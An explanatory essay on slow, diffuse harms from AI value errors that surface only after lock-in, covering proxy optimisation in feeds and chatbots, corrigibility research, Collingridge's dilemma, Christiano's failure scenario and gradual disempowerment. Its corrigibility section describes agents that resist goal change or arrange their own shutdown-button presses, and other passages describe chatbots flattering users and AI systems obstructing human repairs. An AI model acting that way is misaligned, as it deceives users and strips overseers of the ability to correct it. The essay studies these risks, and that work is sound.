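# Slow, widespread harms from AI value errors that are noticed only after lock-in

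## How a wrong objective gets corrected, and what can make correction late

A value error is a difference between what an AI system works towards, whether by design or through training, and what the people it affects would want on reflection. Some value errors are immediately obvious, as when a customer-service chatbot insults customers. Others harm each person only slightly but build up over years and spread across many users or institutions. A common plan for both kinds is to release the system, watch for problems and fix them. This works least well for slow errors, because by the time anyone traces the harm to the system, people may depend on it too heavily to give it up.

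Suppose engineers train a social media feed to maximise the time people spend on it, and it works as designed. To use invented figures, the feed might keep each of 100 million people scrolling for six minutes a day longer than they would choose if they thought about it, a total of ten million hours a day. Few people would complain about six minutes, and many would feel at most a vague regret. This is diffuse harm, which is spread so thinly over many people or institutions that no single case shows it clearly. It may also be delayed harm, which appears long after the use that caused it, or only once it has built up.

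### What a feed learns from

Such a feed is a recommender system, software that chooses and orders what each user sees. For every post it could show, a statistical model uses what this user and similar users did before to estimate how likely the user is to click or reply, or how many seconds the user will stay. The software sorts the posts by these estimates and records what the user does next, and training on that record makes the model's later estimates more accurate. If the model estimates forty seconds for a video and fifteen for a note from an old friend, the software puts the video first. The software records the same sixty seconds whether the user is glad to have spent that minute or regrets it, so more training of this kind will never teach the model to distinguish the two.

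Time spent is a proxy objective here, a measurable stand-in that a system optimises in place of what people care about. Engagement optimisation means ranking or responding so as to maximise measured use. The Daily Journal reported that, at a trial over social media addiction, a lawyer showed jurors internal milestones that projected daily Instagram use rising from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 by 2026. Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, disputed that such benchmarks reflected an effort to maximise scrolling. He described time spent as a proxy for whether users find the platform valuable. In a deposition that Fortune (2026) covered, he conceded that time spent had been "one of the major engagement goals" and said that the company had focused on other metrics since about 2017.

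It is reasonable to use time spent as a proxy for value, because people tend to spend time on what they value and no company can ask every user for a considered judgement after every post. But optimisation favours whatever raises the measure, including things of no value to the user.

Chatbots can acquire a similar fault by a different route. Developers commonly collect people's ratings of a chatbot's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then train the chatbot to give answers that the second model rates highly. This treats approval as a measure of helpfulness. The two usually coincide, but a flattering answer may earn a better rating than a useful one. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a user who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic,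 plausible and within the rules, but over many sessions the replies may make it harder for the user to consider any other reading of the quarrel. The paper presents this as an illustration and does not claim that it happens in every system. It adds that the effect could be stronger in chatbots than in feeds, because a feed mostly picks among existing items, while a chatbot composes its answer to fit the user's latest objection and, where memory is switched on, carries what it has learned about the user into the next session.

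### Corrigibility as a hedge

Nobody knows how to write down everything that people care about, so one line of safety research has the more modest goal of building systems that people can correct. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) says that programmers are unlikely to specify complex goals perfectly on the first try, and argues that a capable agent with the wrong goal would, by default, have a reason to keep it. An agent that maximises some quantity U will usually achieve more U if it goes on maximising U, so it rates any change to its goal as a loss, even if it can work out that its programmers meant to give it a different goal.

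Corrigibility is the disposition to let authorised people correct, retrain or shut down the system all the same. Soares and colleagues ask four things of a corrigible agent:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers.
- It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least to report them.
- It preserves people's ability to correct it, including in any new systems that it builds.

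Corrigibility is a hedge against slightly wrong values because it lowers the standard for the first attempt. Nayebi (2026) likewise presents corrigibility as a more neutral target than all of human value. The wider strategy of accepting that an AI's values may be somewhat wrong, and relying on people to notice and fix the errors, can be called correction-based safety.

Building the disposition is harder than it sounds. Soares and colleagues studied a toy agent with a shutdown button. It pursues a normal goal, U_N, if nobody presses the button and a shutdown goal, U_S, if somebody does. If shutdown scores too low, the agent gains by preventing the press; if it scores too high, the agent gains by causing one. So they added a compensating term to the shutdown score:

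f = E[U_N, given no press] − E[U_S, given a press]

E stands for the expected value, so the agent now expects the same score whether or not the button is pressed. It shuts down when told to and has no incentive to stop people from reaching the button. But it also has no incentive to make sure that the machines it builds obey the button, and it does have an incentive to arrange for the button to be pressed when things go badly. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent on heads and 0 on tails. Watching the toss has an expected value of 5. If the agent first builds an arm that presses the button on tails, then "no press" can only mean heads and the calculation returns 10, so the agent builds the arm. The 2015 paper left this problem open.

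Even a complete solution to corrigibility, in the sense above, would not help with the feed from the opening example, which is already about as correctable as software gets. Its engineers could change the ranking formula at any time, but they leave it alone because they do not know that anything is wrong. Corrigibility makes a system accept correction, but it does not help people discover that correction is needed. Soares and colleagues remark that people can stop and modify contemporary systems "when a bug is discovered". In their model, the button press is an event with some probability, and the mathematics does not cover how the programmers come to want to press it.

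### Correction as a chain of dates

The time between when a deployed system starts causing harm and when the harm is corrected can be divided into stages. The harm first becomes visible when somebody notices that something is getting worse. Attribution follows when investigators show that a particular system caused the harm and did not merely accompany it. Then the people with the power to act agree on a remedy, and finally the remedy takes effect.

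Against this chain runs another date, that of lock-in. Lock-in is a state in which changing or removing a system is technically possible but too costly, too unpopular or too politically blocked to happen; businesses may, for instance, have rebuilt their work around it. Correction succeeds only if the chain ends before lock-in. If harm begins at time h, the four delays between the dates are d₁ to d₄, and lock-in arrives at L, the condition is

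h + d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄ < L

The table applies this to two versions of an imaginary AI system launched in year 0. All the numbers are invented.

| Event | Harm that shows quickly | Harm that shows slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Harm begins | Year 1 | Year 1 |
| Harm becomes visible | Year 2 | Year 4 |
| Harm is attributed to the system | Year 3 | Year 6.5 |
| Remedy is agreed | Year 4 | Year 7.5, if at all |
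| Remedy takes effect | Year 4.5 | Year 8, if at all |
| Lock-in | Year 6 | Year 6 |

In both columns, regulators and developers need a year to agree on a remedy and six months to carry it out. They finish eighteen months before lock-in in the left-hand column, but would finish two years after it in the right-hand one. The whole difference comes from the time needed to see the harm and trace it. The "if at all" is there because, once people cannot bear to lose the system, a finding that it harms them may lead to no remedy.

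Several things can delay the early steps of correction. Using a system may cause a preference shift, a change in what a person wants or values, so that users stop minding what they would once have called a loss. Noticing errors also takes verification capacity, which is people's ability to detect a given kind of error without automated help. That ability can decline through deskilling, when a machine does the work that would have kept people in practice, or newcomers may never acquire it.

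It can be hard to tell whether an AI system caused a harm. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who grows more isolated while using an assistant. The assistant may be contributing to the isolation, the user may have turned to it because of the isolation, or both. The cleanest way to tell is a holdout group, users whom the developer keeps off the system, or on an older version, to measure its long-run effects. Detecting a small harm requires large groups. By the standard formula, an experiment that should detect a real effect four times in five needs about 63 people per group if the effect is half a standard deviation (the usual spread of an outcome among people), and about 6,300 if it is a twentieth of one. A large platform has enough users for this, but if nobody set a holdout group aside at the start, and everyone now uses the system or lives among people who do, the comparison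 may no longer be possible.

Meta's dispute with American states shows roughly how long the links can take. According to Ortutay's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026), newspaper reports about harm to young users began in 2021, 29 states sued in 2023, and in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states. The proposed terms include a hard cap on children's daily time on Instagram and Facebook. The agreed remedy came about five years after the first reports, and by Zuckerberg's account the company had moved away from time spent as a main goal some four years before those reports.

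The case fits the chain imperfectly. The states accused Meta of deliberately designing features to addict children and of hiding this from the public, which would be misconduct rather than an oversight. The settlement also ended the trial before the jury reached a verdict, so the parties agreed on a remedy even though researchers still dispute how much of the harm the platforms caused.

### Wiener's warning and Collingridge's dilemma

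In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) discussed machines that learn to play checkers better than their programmers. He warned that if we use a machine "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere once we have started it", we had better be quite sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want.

Wiener thought an off switch was not enough, since people may lack the information they need to know when to use it. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles cannot stand up because he cannot sense the position of his body. In Wiener's industrial example, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum productivity, and the owner may go bankrupt from a huge stock of unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

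Wiener mostly had in mind machines that act too fast for people to follow. A feed that alters habits over a decade is the reverse case, because it acts too slowly for people to notice. Wiener wrote that the same sort of problem arises whenever two controllers on very different time scales act together, whichever is faster.

Twenty years later David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, stated the difficulty in general terms in *The Social Control of Technology*. The best-known version of the dilemma, reproduced in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), begins "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets out the argument. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it has or will have them and be able to change it. Early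 on they can change it but do not know enough to justify doing so. Later they know, but change has become expensive and slow. Collingridge's example was the motor car. In 1908 its design and use were easy to alter, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol.

Collingridge saw no hope in better forecasting and recommended decisions that are easy to correct, which he called "corrigible". He used the word thirty-five years before Soares and colleagues defined it for AI, and he meant something broader by it. For him, a decision is highly corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and can soon undo all but a little of the damage. An AI system could meet all four of the conditions for a corrigible agent while the decision to deploy it to a billion people was hardly corrigible by Collingridge's standard. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge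 and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more than they engage with his remedies. Those remedies include keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few very large ones.

The remedies cost money, and Croy objects that the advice to pay for corrigibility came with no estimate of how much. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring the air either. Some mistakes will also be too trivial or too rare to justify the expense. Croy's answer is that ignorance never stays so complete for long. The effects of an electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of the first cars had been. Chatbots look more like the electric car, since they arrived after years of experience with feeds, and Li and colleagues use that experience to suggest what developers should measure. Knowing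 roughly where to look should shorten the wait before a harm becomes visible, but it helps less with the later steps toward correcting it.

People disagree about how often correction will come in time. Some expect that slow harms from AI will usually be noticed only after they have become impractical to reverse, so waiting for clear evidence means acting too late. Others expect societies to correct these harms as they have corrected earlier ones, with better AI helping people notice and trace them sooner. Sceptics doubt that there is so much to correct. They argue that many of the alleged harms are small or unproven, and that some of the alleged errors are just systems giving people what they want.

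## The case that harm shows only after reversal has become impractical

The most pessimistic view of slow harms is that AI value errors will usually be locked in before anyone corrects them. Several writers have argued for parts of this view, and their arguments fit together as follows.

1. Developers train AI systems to raise what they can measure, which leaves out part of what people care about.
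2. If the systems keep getting better at raising the measure, people eventually lose more in what it leaves out than they gain in what it covers.
3. Each person's loss is small and builds up slowly, so investigators need years to see it and longer to trace it to a system.
4. During those years people and institutions come to depend on the system, and they lose some of the skill, money or political influence that they would need to give it up.
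5. For some important systems, giving the system up is no longer realistic by the time anyone has shown that it causes harm.

Therefore, for those systems, the plan of releasing, watching and correcting will fail, and anyone who waits for clear evidence will act too late.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the argument depends on whether they are true. Premise 1 is empirical, and few people dispute it. Premise 2 has a mathematical core, but whether real feeds and chatbots meet its mathematical conditions is an empirical question. Premises 3, 4 and 5 are entirely empirical. The argument depends most on premise 5, because it compares how fast investigation proceeds with how fast dependence grows.

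### Getting what people can measure

The first part of Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a slow AI catastrophe. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks this is more realistic than the usual picture, in which a malicious machine takes its makers by surprise.

Suppose a campaigner wants Bob to vote for Alice. She can try many messages, see which ones work and send more of those. Trial and error suits any goal that people can measure within a short time. It does not suit a friend who wants to help Bob work out whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, because no quick result will show which advice was good. Christiano lists five pairs of goals that differ in this way:

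| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them work out what is true |
| Reducing their feeling of uncertainty | Increasing their knowledge of the world |
| Raising the life satisfaction they report | Helping them live a good life |
| Reducing reported crime | Preventing crime |
| Increasing their wealth on paper | Increasing their real control over resources |

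Companies and governments already tend to pursue what is in the left-hand column. Christiano expects machine learning to push them much further, because it can search through enormous numbers of strategies and keep whatever raises the measured number. At first this helps, because a company that pursues profit mostly has to make things that people want. Eventually, he writes, pursuing profit will mostly mean manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft.

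People notice some of this and respond with better measures and new rules. Christiano is pessimistic about the next stage, when the economy has grown too complicated for unaided people to work out what to repair. They hand that job to AI systems as well, and those systems also pursue something measurable. Anyone who then attempts a large repair faces opposition from millions of systems, because the repair would obstruct their simple goals.

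People may never all agree that something has gone wrong. They get richer for a while. Many sense that society is heading in a bad direction, but well-informed observers disagree in good faith about whether the AI systems' purposes are any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. A country that slows down on its own falls behind its rivals.

Inspection may not help much either. In the discussion under his essay, Christiano considered AI systems trained to produce results that people rate as acceptable on video. He expected such systems to avoid killing anyone, but he also expected the videos to keep looking fine after things had gone badly wrong, because the problems would lie in facts too complicated for people to follow.

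All of this is a forecast for which Christiano offered no data. His median expectation was that people would solve enough of the alignment problem to avoid catastrophe. He also conceded that the whole episode might look brief to an onlooker, since he expected AI this capable to arrive only shortly before technological change became extremely fast. In that case the harm would happen quickly, and institutions like those that took five years to get from the first newspaper reports about Instagram to a settlement would be too slow to respond in time.

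### A feed that trades friendship for use

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalize the second premise in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe the world by L attributes that people value, and welfare, U, rises with each one. Because time, money and attention are limited, only combinations of attributes that satisfy a constraint, C ≤ 0, are possible. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The designers give an AI system a proxy objective that covers only J of the L attributes. The system then changes the world step by step to raise the proxy as high as the constraint allows.

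The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, works through a version with only two attributes, and the same numbers can describe a social media feed. Let x be how much people use the feed, which the company measures, and let y be the quality of their friendships, which it does not. Welfare is x + y. Both take attention, and the limit is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

so each extra unit of either attribute costs twice as much attention as the unit before. At launch x and y are both 3. That takes 16 of the 20 units of attention and gives a welfare of 6.

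| Stage | Use of the feed (x) | Friendship (y) | Welfare (x + y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| Feed has taken up the spare attention | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Feed has begun to displace friendship | 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| Displacement continues | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Friendship reaches a floor of 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| The same feed if the floor is −10 | 4.32 | −10 | −5.68 |

In this sequence the feed first takes up the four spare units of attention, and people gain. A reviewer at that stage would rightly call it a success. After that, the feed can raise use only by taking attention away from friendship, and each unit of friendship lost adds less use than the one before. Lowering y from 3 to 2 adds 0.42 to use, but lowering it from 1 to 0 adds only 0.08. The feed keeps lowering y because it is rewarded for any gain in x, whatever happens to y. If friendships can become worse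 than nothing, by turning into feuds for instance, the feed will lower y by ten more units to raise x by another 0.07.

The company sees only usage figures, which never fall. Their growth slows, but that happens with almost any maturing product.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two general results. First, if the optimisation converges, it converges to a state where every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum, because until then the system can still increase a measured attribute by reducing an omitted one. Second, welfare eventually falls below any given level, provided that some omitted attribute has a low enough minimum and that, for every number u, the set of states that satisfy the constraint (C ≤ 0) and have welfare of at least u (U ≥ u) is compact. Roughly, the compactness condition means that pushing the world ever further in one direction eventually violates the constraint or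 brings welfare below u.

Their illustration is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Welfare is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The site begins with plenty of diversity and well-being. Whichever two attributes the designers choose to optimise, the system eventually leaves people worse off than when it started.

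### What the remedy takes for granted

One correction method in the same paper is to forbid the AI system to change any attribute that its proxy leaves out. In the two-attribute example, this would stop the feed at the second row, with welfare at 6.58. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that this is hard to do when there are many neglected attributes and nobody has a list of them. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) counts their model among the arguments for limiting how hard AI systems optimise. Such a limit could also stop the feed at the second row if somebody knew when to apply it.

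The other method is closer to what companies do. At regular intervals a person looks at the state of the world and either gives the system a new proxy or switches it off. To choose the new proxy, the person works out each attribute's sensitivity, which is the welfare gained per unit of resources spent on it:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the current level of attribute i. The person then tells the system to pursue the J attributes with the highest sensitivities. As long as the system wastes nothing and does not move too far between reviews, each round leaves people better off.

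In the third row, the feed has x at 4 and y at 2. A small increase in x takes attention in proportion to 2⁴, or 16, and a small increase in y takes it in proportion to 2², or 4. A unit of attention therefore adds four times as much welfare when people spend it on friendship, and anyone who knew this would direct the feed toward y. But the calculation requires knowing the value of y. In the formal model, at the start of every round the human sees the state of the world up to that moment, including the attributes that the proxy leaves out.

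Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state that the system must not change the world too quickly for people to react. A feed that wears down friendships over ten years meets this condition but not the requirement that people see the neglected attribute fall. In their own example, they describe community well-being as "extremely challenging to measure". Their result therefore supports correction only where people can measure what the proxy neglects.

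### Neth's objections to the theorem

Neth thinks that optimising proxies is dangerous but that the theorem about falling welfare does not properly explain why. The theorem shows only that welfare would fall a long way if the floors were low enough, and they might not be. For example, if the feed starts at x = 2 and y = 2, welfare starts at 4. The feed ends at x = 4.25 and y = 0, as before, so people end up slightly better off, although their friendships have fallen to the floor.

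The compactness condition also rules out any measure of welfare that has a lowest possible value. This is a strong restriction, because there may well be a limit to how bad things can get. Neth rescales welfare in the two-attribute example to run from 0 to 1, without changing the ranking of states. Optimising the proxy still leads to the same bad outcome, but the theorem no longer applies.

Neth's remark about time matters more for premise 5. The results describe where optimisation ends up in the long run, but not how fast it gets there. Without further assumptions about how the system changes over time, the model is consistent with a feed taking three years to do more harm than good, or three hundred. It therefore offers some support for premise 2 but none for the claim that lock-in comes before correction.

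Neth proposes two conditions to replace compactness. Minimal Balance holds if at least one neglected attribute is above its floor in the best feasible state. Maximising the proxy then cannot lead to that state. Actual Balance, the stronger condition, holds if some neglected attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state in which it is at its floor is worse than today. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than if nobody had built the system.

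The feed that starts at 3 and 3 meets the stronger condition, because welfare without friendship can reach only 4.25, which is less than 6, but the feed that starts at 2 and 2 does not. Whether a feed meets the condition therefore depends heavily on how much the unmeasured parts of life contribute to welfare now. That is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from person to person, since someone with close friends has more to lose to a feed than someone with none.

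Neth also calculates the loss in the example. The best feasible state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a welfare of 6.64. Maximising the proxy instead loses about 2.4, so people should be willing to sacrifice up to that much welfare to find out what they really want and pursue it directly. Croy found this kind of estimate missing from Collingridge's advice to pay for corrigibility, but nobody can calculate it without already being able to measure welfare.

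The same difficulty affects the remedy of updating the proxy. Neth points out that if people could measure every attribute, they would hardly need proxies. He suggests a less demanding rule, which is to use the best proxy available, watch only whether life is getting better or worse overall, and stop optimising when it gets worse. This requires people to know the direction of change but not its size, and Neth considers it plausible for public policy. The rule would still fail for a harm too small to distinguish from everything else that changes in ten years. Neth adds that legal or institutional reasons may keep an organisation optimising after it has noticed the decline.

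### Why small harms are hard to detect

A safety team that reads a sample of a chatbot's replies may find a dangerous one, copy it and assign someone to fix it. This method misses harms that depend on a long history of use. Li and colleagues give the name trajectory neglect to the habit of underestimating such harms because safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. They offer three reasons why the harms are hard to see:

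- Salience. A gradual loss of confidence, or of willingness to consider other views, leaves nothing as clear as a dangerous reply for an investigator to inspect.
- Attribution. Users bring their own beliefs, needs and relationships to a chatbot, and an institution's decisions reflect its own habits as well as the AI's recommendations.
- Measurement. Researchers have to choose an outcome, a period, a baseline and a size of change that matters. An average may hide a group that suffers badly, while a careless search through many groups will turn up false alarms.

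They add a caution that applies to some pessimists: the difficulty of detecting a harm does not show whether the harm exists. If no signal would be expected whether or not a feed damages friendships, the lack of one is very little evidence either way. A change in a user is also not by itself a harm, since people often ask for advice because they want to change their beliefs or actions.

Small effects can be hard to detect statistically. Suppose researchers assign n people to use a system and n people to go without it, then compare the two groups' averages. Chance alone typically makes the averages differ by about √(2/n) standard deviations (SD), which is called the standard error. By convention, researchers treat a difference as real only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To pass that test in four trials out of five, the true effect must exceed that threshold by another 0.84 standard errors,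 for a total of 2.8. Setting the true effect in SD, d, equal to 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives about 16/d² people per group.

Halving the effect therefore quadruples the number of people a trial needs. Detecting an effect of 0.05 SD takes 6,400 people per group, while detecting an effect of 0.02 SD takes 40,000.

A harm as small as 0.02 standard deviations (SD) per person can matter across a large population. Suppose that depression scores follow a bell curve, that the worst 5% of 100 million users count as ill, and that a feed then worsens every user's score by 0.02 SD. The proportion who count as ill rises to about 5.21%, which is roughly 210,000 more people, none of whom could tell that the feed had made the difference.

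If the harm builds up, it becomes easier to detect as the comparison group disappears. Suppose it grows by 0.02 standard deviations a year. A trial of one year's use would need 40,000 people per group to detect the harm. After ten years the effect would be 0.2 standard deviations and 400 per group would be enough, but the researchers would have to find 400 people who had spent ten years without the system and were otherwise like the users. Once nearly everyone has adopted it, those who still refuse are likely to differ from users in other ways too.

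A system may also affect people who do not use it. A teenager who deletes a social media app still goes to school with classmates who use it, and may miss plans they make on it. If non-users suffer half as much harm as users, the two groups differ by only half the true effect, and detecting a harm of 0.02 SD takes 160,000 people per group. If non-users suffer as much as users, comparing the groups cannot reveal the harm at any sample size.

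Researchers can still pay people to quit a system after everyone has adopted it. Such an experiment measures what happens when one person leaves and everyone else stays, which may be quite different from what would happen if the system did not exist. They can also compare life before and after the system arrived, but they must then separate its effects from those of everything else that changed in the same years.

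A large company could overcome these difficulties. The 80,000 people in a trial to detect an effect of 0.02 SD are only 0.008% of a billion users. But the company would have to set up a holdout group early, survey people about their lives as well as count their clicks, and continue for years. Outside researchers may lack the access to do this. The statistics therefore support premise 3 as a prediction of what happens when nobody plans ahead, but they do not show that slow harms are undetectable.

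### How people could lose the power to reverse course

Ordinary dependence on a useful product can support Premise 4. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues for a more ambitious version, in which AI could remove people's influence over society as a whole without any machine seizing power.

In their account, economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well at present, for two reasons. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also need people to function, which creates an incentive to keep people reasonably well off. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

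Employers need workers, and workers spend their wages on what they want. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI does the work, by default the money stops going mainly to workers, and companies have less reason to make what workers want. Governments likewise need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. In culture, a practice that ruins the communities that follow it tends to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it without depending on human followers.

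Everyone involved may be acting sensibly. A company that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that does not. Firms and workers also stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, sometimes before the machines can do the job. This leaves fewer people able to do the work if the machines do it badly.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one part of society to hold another in check can shift the problem from one to the other. If AI takes people's wages, for example, the state can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on the state's payments while the state no longer depended on their taxes, so it would have less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which can ignore their citizens as long as they keep the elites and the army loyal.

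Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive losing some of the state's dependence on citizens that helped create them. But Norway still needs its citizens as workers, soldiers and taxpayers, so it does not show what would happen in a state that did not need them at all. The argument depends on AI replacing human labour much more widely than it has so far.

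If the process did begin, ordinary statistics might not reveal it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a stage in which GDP grows quickly and people live comfortably while their share of economic decisions shrinks. They suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and the complexity of legislation. But they acknowledge that researchers often have no outside reference point for judging how well a whole society serves its members.

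This makes attribution harder than it is with a feed. Each AI system could do what its owner asked while society as a whole drifted away from what people want, so investigators might never find a defective product to blame or recall. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classifies gradual loss of control as a risk with many actors and no single defining event. It concludes that much of the mitigation would have to happen downstream, by managing how AI enters society and making sure that people's needs are met.

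Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that once people have built a collective system far more powerful than themselves, they have no alternative to it, and it could stop them if they tried to undo the change. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he said that the most likely dangerous scenarios involve a world in which very few humans understand the most important domains. People in that position would be unable to check things well enough to notice an error, and if AI had also changed what they wanted, they might not object to the error.

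In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. The decisive hypothesis is that an abrupt, large-scale event would cause it, such as a superintelligent machine turning on its makers. The accumulative hypothesis is that many less severe disruptions would gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes a sudden, irreversible collapse.

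Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined 2040. Personalised propaganda has made public debate almost impossible, hackers have learned to attack power grids through household devices, surveillance has worn down trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Some of these harms come from criminals or governments misusing AI, so the scenario covers more than value errors. It adds to premise 5 the idea that people may correct individual problems and still fail to prevent collapse. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the process includes local recoveries on the way to collapse.

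Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gases, where each emission looks minor but the total may change the climate irreversibly. Climate scientists can track the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, but nobody has an equivalent measure of society's resilience. Kasirzadeh also leaves open how to set the critical thresholds in the accumulative hypothesis. Without them, it is hard to say what evidence would show whether a society was close to one.

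*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both assume technological progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose their influence. Advanced AI needs chip factories, electricity and reliable trade, which a society that is falling apart may be unable to supply. A breakdown could therefore stop dependence on AI from growing, though the breakdown itself would be terrible. Carl Shulman, replying to Christiano, expected one of two extremes: people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and largely undo harms such as Facebook's manipulation of users for clicks, while people who had already lost the power to undo such harms would lose nearly all control over the future.

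## The case that societies and better AI will correct slow harms

Optimists about slow harms mostly accept that AI systems will pursue flawed measures, but they argue that people will still be able to give up a harmful system when they learn what it does. They offer three arguments, any of which could succeed even if the other two failed. Some expect AI to spread slowly enough for institutions to learn along the way. Shulman expected people to use better AI to undo the damage that worse AI had done. Others doubt that anyone would keep following a measure that was visibly giving them bad results.

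### Slow adoption and resilient institutions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. Researchers may invent a new method quickly, but companies then have to build products with it, people have to learn to use the products, and organisations have to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor think there is a separate limit on how fast each stage can happen.

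Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), argues that AI does harm when people deploy it, not when developers train it, so individuals, companies and governments have many chances to step in. For a slow harm, this would delay lock-in. Early users would suffer first, and investigators could trace the harm while most of society did not yet depend on the system.

Slow adoption would also preserve a comparison group of non-users. Suppose again that a harm grows by 0.02 SD for each year of use. If everyone adopts the system within three years, the difference between the first users and the last non-users is at most 0.06 SD, and detecting it requires about 4,400 people per group. If adoption proceeds steadily over twenty years, after ten years the effect among the first users is 0.2 SD, 400 people per group are enough to detect it, and half the population has yet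 to start. The comparison could still be biased, because early adopters may differ from everyone else in other ways.

Some figures suggest that AI adoption has been slow. About 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but in only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, according to slides that Narayanan prepared for a World Bank conference. According to the 2025 guide, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after their release. These figures are more than a year old, so they can't establish how fast adoption is now.

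Narayanan and Kapoor think safety concerns slow adoption most where mistakes are most serious. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply, quotes one of their examples, a sepsis prediction tool from the health records company Epic. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators cautious.

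The sepsis example is less reassuring about slow harms. Sepsis becomes obvious within days, so investigators could count the patients the tool had missed. Nobody can similarly count the people whose friendships a chatbot has gradually narrowed. Companion chatbots and social media feeds also don't usually have to pass the kind of review that medical devices do. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that new AI capabilities now reach users instantly, whereas in the 1990s, high prices and slow connections gave internet users years to adjust.

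Even in high-stakes settings, caution may not be slowing AI adoption enough. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is rapidly becoming integral to American critical infrastructure, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks.

Institutions that are slow to adopt AI may limit its harms at first, but they may also be slow to replace a flawed system. The guide mentions air traffic control, which still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century although the drawbacks of not modernising it are plain. This is good evidence that organisations are slow both to adopt technology and to remove it.

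Besides relying on slowness, Narayanan and Kapoor want societies to build resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they use cybersecurity as the model. When the internet made new kinds of attack possible, companies paid outsiders to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, tested software automatically and got better at distributing fixes. Societies did not respond by restricting access to computers. The transition was rough, and for a while fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, but defenders caught up.

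That essay is mainly about criminals and hostile states misusing AI. The guide says that resilience is also important against more diffuse risks, and that the original essay should have made this clearer. But a flaw-finding programme pays for flaws that the finder can demonstrate. Someone who suspects that a feed is damaging friendships can't demonstrate it without long-run surveys and control groups, which are usually missing. Resilience against slow harms therefore has to include paying people to look for them over many years.

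Governments have so far done little of this, as Narayanan and Kapoor admit. Resilience requires many agencies to cooperate, and they think decades of added veto points and procedure have left the American government bad at that. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, and they describe institutions as an important source of stability that nonetheless needs serious reform. They think societies can adapt to advanced AI, but not with institutions as they are now.

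Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience. It is unclear how much of that will go towards finding slow harms.

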